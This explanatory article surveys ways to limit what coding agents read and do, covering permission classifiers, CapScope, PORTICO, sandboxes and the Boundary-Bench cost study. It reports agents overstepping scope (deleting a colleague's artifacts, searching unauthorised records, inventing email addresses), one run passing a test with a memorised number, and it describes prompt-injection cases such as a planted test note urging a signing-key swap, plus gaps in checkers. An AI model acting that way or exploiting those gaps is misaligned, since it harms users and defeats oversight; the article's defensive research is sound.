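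Docker documents a more thorough ignore file, .agentsignore, for its own file tools. The tools refuse to read or write a matching file, skip it in searches and leave its name out of folder listings. Omitting the name could also keep the agent from seeing an instruction written into it, like the one in Tenable's 2025 example.

All these lists start from broad access and subtract exceptions, so someone has to remember to exclude the payroll folder. They work well for files already known to be sensitive, but are little help in choosing the 300 lines needed to fix the date bug.

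### From approval prompts to automatic approval

A harness can also ask the user before each risky action, but people who see many prompts tend to approve them without reading, as ironPeak did with Claude Code's prompts. OpenAI calls this problem approval fatigue and uses the sandbox to reduce it, since routine commands inside the sandbox need no prompt. Some developers turn the checks off. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* presents automatic approval as a middle option between constant prompts and no checks.

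Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announced auto mode, which uses a classifier, as the default for four subscription plans. Interactive terminal sessions on every plan now normally start in auto mode. For its own use of Codex, OpenAI turns on automatic review and also requires the sandbox, so automatic review is not the only barrier between the agent and the rest of the machine.

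Auto mode does little to limit reading. According to Anthropic, Claude Code first applies any allow, ask or deny rules, then approves read-only actions and edits in the working folder, and sends most of what remains to the classifier. An agent could therefore use its file tools to open all 2,000 files in the running example without the classifier reviewing any of the reads. In an interactive session, the first time a file tool tries to read outside the working folders, Claude Code asks the user whether to allow it, and the user can choose to block such reads from then on.

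The classifier's default rules also allow reading .env files and sending each credential to the service it belongs to, but they block printing a live credential into the transcript. The block limits exposure less than it seems to, because an agent that reads a .env file normally receives the credentials in its context.

Users can state limits during the conversation, and the classifier treats them as reasons to block. If the user says "don't push", it blocks an attempt to publish the code even if its default rules would allow it. But the classifier finds these limits by rereading the conversation each time, so a limit can disappear when the harness compacts the history. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for a hard guarantee. The deny rule matters even more for reading, because calls to the built-in Read tool skip the classifier. If the user says "don't open the payroll folder", only the model's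 compliance prevents it from reading the files there with that tool.

### Checkers can't apply a rule that nobody stated

In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested the permission checkers in Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code. The main tasks involved cancelling jobs, restarting services, deleting old build or experiment files and removing branches. For each task, the benchmark defined which jobs, services, files or branches the agent was allowed to change.

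In one task, the user asked the agent to delete stale experiment artifacts for a range of tickets. The benchmark allowed it to delete only the user's own artifacts, but the request did not mention this. The agent tried to delete a colleague's artifacts, and the checker approved.

Across the benchmark, Claude Code's checker approved 54% of the out-of-scope actions its agent proposed, Qwen Code's 80% and Codex's 93%. The checkers also blocked legitimate work. Codex's checker blocked 7% of out-of-scope actions and 10% of authorized ones, so it was no better than chance at telling them apart. For the other products, the difference between the two block rates was also too small to be statistically significant.

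These figures make the checkers look worse than they are. For 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions, the rule the agent broke appeared in neither the user's request nor earlier tool output. A careful human reviewer might have asked whose artifacts to delete, but could not have found the answer in either.

Using a stronger model did not make up for the missing rule. Codex's checker approved 77 of 84 out-of-scope actions with its usual model and 82 with a stronger one. Claude Code's checker approved 10 of 24 with its usual model and one with a stronger one, but only because the stronger model refused to complete the second stage of the check and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. On a separate set of 224 authorized actions, false blocks rose from 23 to 134.

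Yang and colleagues then added a statement of scope to each request, such as permission to delete only artifacts in the development environment that belong to the user Alex and the login component. They gave the checkers the same recorded actions again:

| Product | Out-of-scope actions approved, without and with the statement | Authorized actions blocked, without and with the statement |
|---|---|---|
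| Claude Code | 67% → 8% | 42% → 2% |
| Codex | 92% → 20–26% | 10% → 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% → 20% | 29% → 2% |

Both kinds of error fell, which is better than the trade-off Noyan found when moving a threshold. The improvement is also much larger than the considerable variation between runs. With the original requests, Claude Code's checker made 13, 10 and 16 mistakes on the same 24 out-of-scope actions in three runs.

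Stating the scope had an even stronger effect on the agents. When all three repeated the 128 tasks this way, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in the 384 runs. With the original requests, the three products had ended 13, 54 and 24 of the 128 tasks with out-of-scope changes. The share of tasks that ended in exactly the right state rose from 25% to 94% for Claude Code and from 34% to 99% for Codex. Qwen Code reached only 49%, partly because it kept trying to write files it wasn't allowed to.

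Clear instructions therefore prevented most violations before the checker was needed. But the statements came from the benchmark's answers, so they were always correct and complete, while real users will sometimes forget a condition or get it wrong. There was also no attacker trying to make the agents ignore the statements.

### What a checker needs to see

Some mistakes remained because the checker lacked information about the target. A command to cancel a job may contain only the job's number, while the owner's name is in the output of an earlier search. The checkers in Claude Code and Qwen Code do not read tool outputs. In a common test procedure with several models, checkers that knew the scope but not the outputs approved 60% of out-of-scope job cancellations, compared with 4% for checkers that also saw the outputs.

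Giving checkers more to read creates a security risk. Anthropic removes tool results from the requests that Claude Code sends to its classifier, so that hostile text in a file or web page can't influence the classifier directly. A harness might get most of the benefit of extra context by passing on only the job's owner and component from a trusted database. Yang and colleagues found that such details helped once the scope was clear, but they did not test this approach against prompt injection.

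Codex's checker rated each action separately for authorization and risk, and sometimes let low risk outweigh missing authorization. In one run with the scope stated, it rated 30 actions as poorly authorized and of medium risk, and approved 16 of them. The explanations for 15 of the 16 mentioned that the action was reversible or limited in scale. This reasoning would be especially unsafe for reading files, because a read can irreversibly disclose a password even though it changes nothing.

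### Written scope for reading

All the out-of-scope actions that Yang and colleagues studied were attempts to change jobs, services, artifacts or branches, so the results bear only indirectly on what an agent should read. A user usually knows whose artifacts the agent may delete but rarely knows which files contain the cause of a bug, so a written instruction can't reliably specify the smallest set of files the agent needs. It can still set useful limits, such as telling the agent to stay out of payroll, use only test data or ask before opening another team's folder.

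For ordinary code that an agent doesn't need, a written instruction may be the only limit worth setting, since one unnecessary look at the currency module does little harm. A production password needs an enforced limit because a single mistake can expose it. Limits also need to be enforced when an agent reads text from strangers.

Many written rules have no built-in control that can fully enforce them. In *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny*, Ting Yan (2026) examined security rules in 481 public CLAUDE.md files and checked whether Claude Code had a built-in control that could enforce each rule in full. Only 4.4% of the rules had one on a strict reading, and about 14% to 17% did on looser readings. The search for rules missed about a third of the rules in a sample of files, so these percentages may not hold for all the rules in the files.

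A deny rule can enforce an instruction that names a command or folder, such as "do not run rails credentials" or "do not read the payroll folder". No built-in permission rule can enforce "never commit secrets or tokens", because that requires inspecting the contents of a commit. Enforcing "do not read personal data" requires someone to find that data first, including any real birth dates in test files.

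The developer gets no warning about the difference, because both rules are ordinary sentences in the same file. Yan suggests that harnesses show which rules are enforced by a control and mark the rest as advice. A team can also write extra checks. Dhuri cites ContextCov, a system that turns the rules in an AGENTS.md file into checks that run outside the model. Compliance was 88.3% with ContextCov and 67.0% when the model received the same rules only in its prompt.

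## Limits enforced outside the model: CapScope and PORTICO

CapScope and PORTICO check the agent's actions outside the model, as ContextCov does, but they set the limits separately for each task. CapScope gives each subagent its own share of the access, and PORTICO withdraws access when the subtask that needed it ends.

### A list of permissions that later text can't change

A coding agent's tools normally use the user's access to act on whatever the model names. *Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) presents CapScope, which makes the harness first check whether the agent making a request has permission for it.

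Before the agent opens any file, CapScope makes a preliminary model call that receives only the user's request and the names of the project's files and folders. The model predicts which files and commands the task will need. The harness checks that the prediction is well formed, converts it into a list of permissions and freezes the list for the session. It stores the list outside the model's context, so hostile text that the agent reads later can't add to it. A hostile file name could still reach the preliminary call, and the trial did not test that.

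The main agent, called the orchestrator, then assigns work to subagents and requests some of the permissions for each one. The harness grants those within the frozen list and drops the rest. It checks every tool call against the permissions of the subagent that made it, and if none applies, it blocks the call and tells the model. The harness can also ask the user to approve a single extra permission, which would help when the prediction has missed a file, as AuthBench suggests will happen often.

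### Capabilities and how they narrow

A capability in CapScope consists of an action type (reading, writing or running a command) and a test on the action's arguments. For reading and writing, the test checks whether the path lies within a certain file or folder. For commands, it checks whether the program and its first arguments match an allowed entry.

Let *e* be the action type and *φ* the test, which returns true or false for any arguments *a*. An agent that holds the capability (*e*, *φ*) may make a call of type *e* with arguments *a* if *φ*(*a*) is true.

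For the date-parsing bug, the frozen list might include a capability to write anywhere in the folder src. The orchestrator can narrow this to the single file src/parser.py before passing it to the subagent that repairs the parser. In general, an agent can pass on (*e*, *φ′*) if it holds some (*e*, *φ*) such that

for every *a*, if *φ′*(*a*) is true, then *φ*(*a*) is true

The only path that passes the narrow test, src/parser.py, also passes the broad one, but src/report.py passes only the broad test. A subagent that may write only to the parser therefore can't obtain or pass on the right to write to the whole folder.

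The harness works out where a path leads before checking whether access is allowed. A request for src/../payroll/salaries.csv starts with an allowed folder but leads to the payroll folder, so it fails. The harness also splits chained commands and checks each one, so permission to run the tests doesn't cover other commands in the chain.

### The agent that reads the hostile text can't act on it

In Bouras and colleagues' main example, a developer asks for a fix to a login module whose tests are failing. The task requires reading the project, writing to the source folder and running tests. The orchestrator permits one subagent, the runner, to read the test folder and run the tests, and another, the patcher, to edit the source.

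An attacker has planted a test file that prints an official-looking note with the test results. The note says that a signing key has changed and gives a new one to put in a particular source file. The attacker knows this key and could use it to forge logins. The runner reads the note and tries to make the change, but it has no write capability, so the harness blocks the edit.

A deny list wouldn't have caught this edit, since the target is an ordinary source file. A single policy for the whole task would also have allowed it, because the task requires writing to the source folder.

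### The 300 trial runs

Bouras and colleagues tested CapScope on five small Python projects, each with one bug and a failing test suite. They placed hostile text in one of five places: the README, an AGENTS.md file, a skill file, a source comment or the test output. The text asked the agent to edit a file or run a utility in the project. Either action would have been plausible in another task, but neither was needed to fix the bug. They ran each combination of project and location three times under each of four sets of limits, for a total of 300 runs. All runs used Qwen3.5-Flash and the same division of work between agents.

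| Limits | Injected action carried out | Repairs completed | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47 of 75 | 72 of 75 | 145 s |
| Fixed deny list | 46 of 75 | 70 of 75 | 140 s |
| One policy per task, shared by all agents | 33 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 194 s |
| CapScope | 3 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 316 s |

The fixed deny list blocked familiar dangers such as .env files and recursive deletion but made almost no difference. The shared policy removed access that the task didn't need and helped somewhat. Most of the improvement came with CapScope, which also limited each agent to the access it needed.

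With CapScope, the model still attempted the injected action in 34 of the 75 runs, and the harness blocked it in all but three. The model was no better at recognising an attack, so this result strongly supports keeping the check outside the model.

All three successful attacks came through AGENTS.md, out of 15 runs that used that file. An attacker who can choose where to put the text would choose AGENTS.md, so its 20% success rate is more relevant than the overall 4%. With only 15 runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 4% to 48%. CapScope still did much better than the shared policy, which let through 11 of the same 15 attacks.

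The remaining attacks can succeed in two ways. A subagent may receive more than its subtask needs, such as a whole folder instead of one file. Hostile text may also influence how the orchestrator describes a subtask, so that the subagent gets the capability the attacker wants. In both cases the action must be within the frozen list, so the accuracy of the preliminary prediction matters.

CapScope completed as many repairs as the shared policy and four fewer than the setup with no limits, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In two of its seven failures, the preliminary call had left out permission to edit the source. In two others, the runner proposed the right edit, but the edit never reached the patcher. The other three runs fixed the bug but ran out of time.

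The extra time is a real drawback, though it was smaller in a typical run than the average suggests. CapScope's median run took 208 seconds, and five runs that reached the 15-minute limit raised the average. The model often retried the injected action after a refusal, which added steps. A user who was watching could have stopped the retries.

The projects were tiny, so predicting the necessary files was fairly easy. In a large refactor, the preliminary call would have many more chances to miss one.

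### Reading stays mostly open

Every agent in the trial could read the whole repository by default, so the result is mainly evidence about limits on writing and running commands. It provides little evidence about whether an agent can work with less to read.

A team could set narrower read capabilities, but these apply only to the file-reading tool. The harness also lets agents run search and listing commands, such as grep and find, which can inspect files outside an agent's read scope. An agent restricted to the date parser could still use grep to print a line from a file in the payroll folder.

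Permitted actions can also combine into a leak. An agent that may read a file of customer records and edit the project's public documentation can copy a record from one to the other. Both calls pass the check because CapScope tests each call separately and does not track where the text came from. Bouras and colleagues say that CapScope is not a confidentiality mechanism, and they recommend a sandbox for teams that need confidentiality.

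### What an operating-system sandbox adds

A sandbox that blocks access to the payroll folder would close the gap that CapScope leaves with search commands, because the operating system would apply the block to those commands too.

*Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, found that Codex and Gemini CLI have sandboxes for macOS, Linux and Windows, while Claude Code's is optional. Anthropic confirms that it is off by default. If a user turns it on but it can't start, for example because a component is missing, Claude Code runs commands without it unless another setting prevents that.

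OpenAI's *Permissions* describes a Codex profile, still in beta, that blocks sandboxed commands from reading anything on disk except the project and a minimal set of system files that common programs need. A team could go further and allow only part of the project. The profile doesn't govern connected apps or MCP servers, which have their own controls.

Claude Code's sandbox can also hide credentials. For each environment variable the user lists, the sandbox either removes the variable before each command or replaces its value with a placeholder. If it uses a placeholder, a proxy outside the sandbox inserts the real value into requests to approved sites, much like the brokers that keep a key away from the agent. Hiding credentials this way would have prevented much of the exposure in NordLayer's case if the assistant had printed its variables from inside such a sandbox. But the sandbox has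 no built-in list of credentials, so the user has to name each one.

### The compiler may read it, but the agent may not

A sandbox can't always separate what a task's programs need from what the language model needs. *The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not* (Roy, 2026) describes a coding agent working on fluid simulation software. Some files contain models that are unpublished or under restrictive licences. The compiler has to read these files, but their text must not enter the agent's context, because it would then be sent to the provider.

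Roy examined a container, Claude Code's permission rules and its sandbox. None of them could express this rule, because they check the user account, the path or the wording of the command, but not which program is reading the file. The agent starts the compiler, so the compiler runs under the same limits. The build fails if the sandbox blocks the file, but if the sandbox allows it, the agent may be able to get a permitted program to print the contents.

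Roy judged that five of the fifteen ways the text could reach the agent bypassed both the permission rules and the sandbox. Roy based most of these judgments on documentation and reasoning, having seen only two of the fifteen refused in practice, and they apply to one configuration. Over five weeks, the deny list meant to close the gaps grew from 14 rules to 586, all to protect two paths. The rules also interfered with ordinary work. In 54 of 64 refusals, the agent had chained several commands together and only one broke a rule, but the harness rejected them all.

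The test settings in the date-parsing task pose a milder version of this problem, because a sandbox can't let the test script read them while hiding them from the agent's other commands.

Roy's best alternative is to put the protected files under a second user account, which builds the program on request and returns a filtered result. But a useful error message may quote the protected line that caused the error. If the second account returns only "passed" or "failed", the agent can't tell what to fix. Roy concludes that using a second account suits files that are stable and separate from the code under repair.

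### PORTICO: access that ends with the subtask

CapScope's frozen list and a typical sandbox profile last for the whole session. An agent that needs a file for five minutes can therefore open it for hours, even after reading something hostile. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) takes its title from this problem of access that outlasts the reason for it. The paper describes PORTICO, which grants access to such files temporarily.

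Someone first writes a task contract that lists what the agent may use from the start, what it may request later, what it may never use, and which events end a temporary grant. In the main example, the agent must add an optional timeout (a limit on how long a program waits) to a project's interface file. It must then carry the setting over to the serialization file, which converts data into a form that can be stored or sent.

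| Stage | What happens | PORTICO's response |
|---|---|---|
| First access | The task starts | The agent may use the interface file, its test file and the test command |
| Detour | The agent tries to read a note about packaging | Refused, because the contract forbids it |
| Grant | The agent requests the serialization file | Granted, because the contract allows this request |
| Use | The agent reads and edits the file | Allowed |
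| Revocation | The tests pass | The temporary access ends |
| Late use | The agent tries to use the file again | Refused |

The grant gives the agent a handle to the file without opening it. This handle is a reference that works only for that file, the permitted actions and the current grant. When the grant ends, PORTICO removes the handle from the options it shows the model and rejects it if the model tries it from memory. To use the file again, the agent needs a new grant. Its own request isn't enough to get one; a trusted event, such as a person's approval or a new stage of the work, has to reopen access.

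The model can't end or extend a grant by reporting on its own progress. PORTICO accepts only trusted events, such as the result of a test that PORTICO itself launched, because a model under an attacker's influence could claim that the work was still in progress.

### The reuse test

To measure what expiry adds, Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a version that gave the same access at the same moments but never took it back. Both completed all ten runs, and in each run the agent tried to use a temporary file again after the subtask had ended. PORTICO rejected all ten late uses, and the other version allowed all ten.

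The designs imply a perfect split, since only one version removes the access. The test confirms that revocation works and that the agent could finish these tasks without the leftover access. It can't measure how often leftover access leads to harm.

In another test, after a grant had ended, a model received hostile instructions to use the old access to change a file, alter the git data or send something over the network. When the access was not revoked, the model carried out the forbidden action in all six cases. PORTICO blocked the action in all six. Six prepared cases are too few to estimate a rate, but they show that a model will sometimes follow hostile instructions to use leftover access.

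### Someone has to write the contract

PORTICO depends on an accurate task contract. When Santos-Grueiro removed the serialization file from the contract's list of possible requests, the agent couldn't finish the task. When the contract mistakenly allowed the packaging note, PORTICO let the agent read it.

PORTICO recorded no forbidden actions in its main experiments, but the same contract defined both what PORTICO blocked and what the scorer counted as forbidden, so this result is less informative than the completion rates. On 37 repair tasks with five runs each, agents completed 161 of 185 runs (87%) under PORTICO, compared with 180 under a fixed list of allowed tools and files. When agents had only their starting access and couldn't request more, they completed 21% of runs. Agents that start with little access therefore need a way to request more.

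Expiry can also stop legitimate work. In one set of tests on real projects, PORTICO succeeded in 31 of 42 cases, while the version without revocation succeeded in all 42. Some contracts ended access too early or gave the agent no way to renew it. In another set, both versions completed all 14 tasks, so how much work expiry blocks depends heavily on the contract and the model.

Writing a contract for every bug would be tedious, but eight templates covered all 70 contracts in the benchmark, which suggests a team could reuse much of the work. Nobody measured how long the contracts took to write or whether two people would write the same contract for the same bug. Like Aletheia's removal tests, contracts probably suit repeated jobs better than unfamiliar bugs.

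### Revocation can't make a model forget

After access to a file is revoked, any text the agent has already read stays in its context and in any copy the provider keeps. PORTICO controls what the agent can open next, and Santos-Grueiro warns against treating revocation as memory erasure.

Suppose an agent gets temporary access to a file of 400 customer records and reads 100 of them. Ending the access protects the other 300 and any records added later. The agent can still copy the 100 it read into a commit, and an attacker who gains control of the agent can still ask for them. A password in the file would keep working until someone changed it.

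Expiry is therefore much better at preventing late changes than late disclosure. Revoking write access stops the agent from altering the file, but by the time read access is revoked, the agent may already have read everything it needed. This makes the initial decision to grant access the important one for sensitive text.

### Separate contexts for subagents

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes the principle that an agent should give up its permissions, tools and memory access right after each subtask. A harness can come close to this with subagents. A subagent reads the customer file in its own context and returns a short answer, and the harness then stops using that context.

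The provider still receives the records, but the harness doesn't resend them with the main agent's later requests. Any hostile text or passwords in the records also stay out of the main agent's context.

According to Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK*, a subagent in Claude's development kit normally starts without the main conversation and sends back only its final message. The exception is a fork, a subagent that starts with a copy of the whole conversation. A developer can forbid forks, which would be wise if the main agent has read anything sensitive.

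Giving a subagent a separate context doesn't by itself narrow its access. Claude Code's subagents use the same sandbox configuration as the main session, so the sandbox can't give the runner and the patcher different files to read. A developer can limit a subagent's tools, but a runner needs the command tool to run tests, and that tool can do much more. Codex lets a team make a particular subagent read-only, but OpenAI's *Subagents* notes that choices the user made during the session, including turning off the sandbox, override that setting. CapScope's check on each agent is stricter than either arrangement.

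A subagent's final message can also carry an attack from one context to another. Claude Code scans the message for text that imitates the harness or the user and marks what it finds, but it never removes or rewords anything. The scan would not mark a polite sentence that recommends a harmful command.

Two systems restrict the form of the message instead. In *AgentSys* (2026), a short-lived worker reads the untrusted output without seeing the user's request or the earlier conversation. It may return only a small structured result, whose fields the main agent specified beforehand. *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw* (2026), a study of an open-source AI assistant, keeps the agent that reads strangers' text away from the tools that can send or delete things. It reports that separation alone improved resistance to injection 323-fold, and that no attacks succeeded once the messages also had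 to follow a fixed structure. The structure check was simple, though, and according to the study, a cleverer attacker might write a summary that passes.

A fixed structure works well for the runner because the main agent mostly needs to know which tests failed and on which line. It works less well for reading source code, where a few fields would probably lose at least as much detail as the summaries in Sam-Bodden's experiment.

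## Boundary-Bench: what restrictions cost in success and money

Restrictions hurt an agent's performance even when nobody attacks it, because the agent sometimes needs what they withhold. Bouras and colleagues saw only a small drop with CapScope, but they tested it on tiny projects. *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, August 2026) measured the effect on a much larger scale, running twelve pairings of a model and a harness under increasingly tight security settings. Its software, Boundary-Bench, adds the restrictions to an existing benchmark.

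### Three settings, and agents that weren't told

The benchmark was Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks such as compiling a program or setting up a web server. OpenAI's models ran in Codex, Anthropic's in Claude Code, Grok 4.5 in Grok Build, and four other models in a harness called Terminus-2. Each pairing of model and harness attempted every task three times under each setting, for a total of 3,204 runs per setting.

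In the open setting, the agent had administrator rights on its machine, could write anywhere and could contact any website. The middle setting removed only the administrator rights. The strict setting also limited network access to 205 approved domains, mainly code hosts and package registries, and made the disk read-only except for the project, temporary folders and the harness's own files. Linux enforced these restrictions on every program the agent started.

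Nobody told the agents about the limits. An agent that contacted a blocked site received the same error that a web server gives when it refuses a visitor, and a blocked write produced an ordinary "read-only" error. The agent had to work out whether the cause was a security policy, a broken server or its own mistake.

### Paying in success or in money

The strict setting lowered success by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points and raised the cost per task by 16.0% to 167.3% across all twelve pairings. The table shows four of the pairings. The last column divides the cost of all 89 tasks by the number solved.

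| Model | Success, open → strict | Cost of 89 tasks, open → strict | Cost per solved task, open → strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 82.0% → 74.9% | $46.20 → $123.49 | $0.63 → $1.85 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.9% → 74.2% | $45.59 → $58.88 | $0.61 → $0.89 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 73.4% → 55.1% | $113.89 → $138.21 | $1.74 → $2.82 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 71.9% → 53.9% | $13.28 → $15.41 | $0.21 → $0.32 |

Under the restrictions, Grok 4.5's success rate fell the least, but its cost rose by far the most. Claude Sonnet 5's success rate fell the most, while its cost rose by only 21.4%. GPT-5.6 Luna's success rate fell almost as much as Sonnet's, and its cost rose the least. GPT-5.6 Sol is probably a better buy than Grok or Luna for most teams, since it solved about as many tasks as Grok under the strict setting for less than half the money.

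Small differences between pairings don't mean much, because the success rate of a single pairing typically varied by one to five points between repetitions. Grok 4.5's small loss also depends partly on the harness. It lost 7.1 points in Grok Build, but 13.9 when Davidovich and colleagues ran it in Codex.

### Most of the loss came with administrator rights

Luna solved 71.9% of tasks in the open setting, 56.6% without administrator rights and 53.9% in the strict setting, which adds limits on the network and on writing. Removing administrator rights therefore accounts for 15.3 of the 18.0 points it lost, and the added limits for only 2.7. The other pairings followed much the same pattern, losing 14.3 points on average, 12.3 of them from removing administrator rights. Four of them did slightly better in the strict setting than when they lost only administrator rights.

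Network and writing limits may have a larger effect than this suggests. An ordinary user already can't write to the system folders, so most of the harm from a read-only disk occurred before the strict setting was applied. The network limit might also have shown a larger effect if it had come first. Costs kept rising after success had stopped falling. Grok's bill went from $46.20 to $81.59 without administrator rights, then to $123.49 under the strict setting.

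Some of the restrictions' effect on success and spending may not apply to everyday programming. Terminal-Bench normally gives the agent full control of a disposable machine, and many of its tasks involve installing software system-wide. An agent on a developer's laptop usually starts with an ordinary user account.

### Seven tasks that nobody could finish

Some tasks became impossible under the strict setting. To distinguish these from tasks an agent could have solved but didn't, Davidovich and colleagues looked, for each task, for a working solution that obeyed all the restrictions. The benchmark's own solution still worked for 50 tasks. For another 32 they wrote a new one, for example by installing a tool inside the project folder instead of system-wide. The other seven tasks had no permitted solution. Six required writing to a protected place, such as a system folder for programs, and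 one required a dataset from a site that was not on the approved list.

They also found five tests that were too narrow for the strict setting. In one task, the agent had to build the database program SQLite, and every run failed because the test checked for the program only where an administrator would have put it. With a corrected test, 80.6% of the same runs passed.

The published figures imply that about 6.3 of the 14.3 points lost on average came from the seven impossible tasks, 1.1 from tests that checked the wrong place, and the remaining 6.8 from agents failing tasks they could have solved. About half of the loss therefore came from a mismatch between the policy and the work, which a more skilful agent could not have avoided.

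The seven impossible tasks also account for about 60% of Grok's extra spending under the strict setting. It spent roughly $6.84 on each of them, compared with 18 cents in the open setting. On the 82 solvable tasks, Grok lost only 2.4 points and its cost rose by about 68%, compared with 167% across all tasks.

Agents still passed one of the seven in some runs. They had to report the number of tokens in the dataset they couldn't download, and in 13 runs they submitted the right number, which the model may have memorised from training data. The test checked only the number, so these runs counted as successes.

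### How the runs failed

Agents rarely gave up. This is how runs on the 82 solvable tasks ended, with the corrected tests:

| Outcome | Open | Strict |
|---|---|---|
| Solved | 72.5% | 65.1% |
| Ran out of time | 12.0% | 16.4% |
| Finished with a wrong solution | 12.8% | 15.5% |
| Stopped early | 2.4% | 2.7% |

Most of the extra failures were runs that ran out of time, and most of the rest produced a wrong solution. In one statistics task, all 36 runs failed even though nearly every one computed the right answers. Each agent had installed the necessary software where only its own script could find it.

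To find the source of the added cost, Davidovich and colleagues ran Luna on two tasks, 100 times per task in each of the open and strict settings. The typical cost roughly tripled on both tasks under the strict setting, while success stayed at 84% on one and fell from 90% to 29% on the other. They read the 200 restricted runs and found that nearly all the added cost came from workarounds, such as building tools from source code after the normal installation failed. Failed runs cost about as much as successful ones.

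The extra cost and failures were also predictable from whether the benchmark's own solution still worked. On the 50 tasks where it did, success barely changed (73.8% to 71.8%) and costs rose by an average of 14%. On the 32 that needed a new solution, success fell from 70.3% to 54.5% and costs rose to 2.6 times the original. A company could therefore replay a few known solutions under a planned policy before letting agents work under it. If a replay fails because a compiler is missing, the company can install one in advance, which is cheaper than paying an agent to rebuild it on every run and gives the agent no new rights.

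### Reading was never restricted

Boundary-Bench provides little direct evidence about how reading less affects success or cost. The strict setting limited writing, network access and privilege, but agents could still read anything on the disk. In the running example, an agent under the strict setting could open all 2,000 files, including those in the payroll folder. The approved domains also included GitHub and Google's cloud storage, so an agent that obeyed hostile text could still leak a file through an approved site, as in GitLost. Davidovich and colleagues measured how their restrictions affected success and cost, but not how much security they provide.

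A reading limit could do much less harm than Boundary-Bench's restrictions. Most files in a repository have nothing to do with a given bug, so a well-chosen limit might not reduce success or increase spending. But it could be worse in one respect, because an agent can work around a missing tool but not missing information. An agent that can't install a compiler can build one in its own folder, while one that can't open the report generator will probably submit a date fix that looks finished but isn't. A reading limit might therefore lead to fewer expensive runs but more wrong solutions.

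Replaying known solutions would be less useful for predicting how restrictions affect success and spending. A finished patch already contains the result of the search, so it may still run under a reading limit that would have kept an agent from finding the bug.

### What CaMeL and Progent cost

Two systems designed to stop prompt injection are somewhat more relevant, because they restrict what an agent may do with what it reads. CaMeL has a model write a program from the user's request before the model sees any outside text. An interpreter then runs the program, tracks where each value came from and blocks uses that its policy forbids. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that, on a typical task, CaMeL uses 2.82 times the input tokens and 2.73 times the output tokens of an agent without protection.

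CaMeL's effect on success depends heavily on the kind of task. *MetaPermit* (Ma, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) tested it on seven sets of tasks containing planted attacks. With the model Qwen3-235B, success fell from 62.4% to 42.2%. All of the net loss came from three sets of open-ended tasks, where CaMeL completed nothing and the unprotected agent completed 45% to 69%. On the other four sets, which were closer to routine office work, CaMeL did better than the unprotected agent on one and lost at most ten points on the rest. A second model did worse with CaMeL on every set, often because its programs stopped halfway. *MetaPermit* promotes a rival system, but it makes sense that a method that plans the whole task in advance would fail completely at open-ended work, which includes finding bugs.

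Progent, by contrast, lets its rules change during the task. A model writes rules for which tools the agent may use and with which inputs, then proposes updates as the agent learns more. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, report that it cut successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0% on one benchmark while the agent remained about as useful as before. Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026), in *CapLite*, got a less favourable result with 15 open-weight models, most of them small:

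| Protection | Tasks solved without an attack | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.4% | 28,000 |
| Progent | 43.8% | 63,400 |
| CaMeL | 24.9% | 93,700 |

In this test, each model had to write its own rules or program. The rules blocked legitimate actions and let some attacks through. One model failed to produce a working CaMeL program in 68% of runs. A team that runs a small model on its own machines for privacy may therefore lose more by using these protections than a team with a large hosted model.

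### When the agent looks elsewhere

An agent that lacks information may look for it in places it isn't supposed to use. *GapLeak* (Cheong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied web agents that filled in forms for a user, such as a request to return a purchase. When a form asked for something the user had not supplied, agents often searched order histories, contact lists and other records that the user had not authorised for the task, then submitted more than the form required. The forms encouraged this by hinting that extra details would be useful, but they contained no hidden instructions. The assistant in NordLayer's case did something similar when its configuration file was missing.

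Cheong and colleagues tested a mild and a strict instruction based on least privilege. The share of runs that completed the task without unauthorised disclosure rose from 10.3% to 20.8% with the mild instruction and 23.3% with the strict one. Overall task success fell to 38.3% with the mild instruction and 29.8% with the strict one, from a baseline the paper gives as 52.8% in one place and 41.1% in another.

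These restrictions were only instructions, so agents could still access the forbidden records. An enforced limit would have stopped the search but left the agents without the missing information. In the job application task, several models that didn't search for the applicant's email address made one up, and a coding agent that can't see a settings file might likewise guess its contents. Supplying the missing information works better where possible. When agents had complete materials and a form without the hints, they completed 83.3% of tasks, and none of the failures involved unauthorised disclosure.

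### Would it help to tell the agents?

Davidovich and colleagues did not test whether agents do better when they know the limits, but their results suggest that agents could save money by stopping sooner on impossible tasks. If Grok had recognised the seven impossible tasks and stopped after spending what it normally spends on them, it would have avoided about 60% of its extra cost under the same policy. The benchmark would still have counted those runs as failures, but a user would much rather learn early that the task needs a blocked site than pay for hours of workarounds.

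Agents also wasted effort by repeating blocked requests. In the runs with complete logs, about 62% of blocked network requests went to a destination the policy had already blocked in the same run. Some of these were automatic retries by package installers. Blocked writes, which produce an error that sounds final, led to no repeated attempts. A network error with the message "this site is blocked by policy" might have a similar effect.

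Experiments with other systems found modest gains from explaining a refusal. Ma and colleagues selected 70 cases in which their system blocked an action. The agent completed the task in 50% of the blocked runs when the system gave a reason and suggested what to do next, compared with 32.5% when it only said that the call was denied. *LEANGUARD* (2026) reports a smaller effect for another checker. With explanations, agents recovered from 9.1% of denied actions, up from 5.5%, and overall task success rose from 68.9% to 70.9%, a difference that could be chance.

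Telling agents about limits could also make them give up too early. On the 32 tasks that needed an unusual solution, an agent had to keep trying after the normal route failed. An agent that has just read a list of prohibitions might instead conclude that the task can't be done. It would probably help to state what is allowed as well, such as a folder where the agent may install its own tools.

### Would it help to let them ask?

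Being able to request access matters more when the agent is missing a file, because no explanation will reveal the file's contents. Consistent with this, agents in PORTICO's tests that could request more access completed far more repairs than agents limited to their initial access. Cursor's *run modes* describes a version of this in a product, where a blocked agent can try another approach or ask the user for approval.

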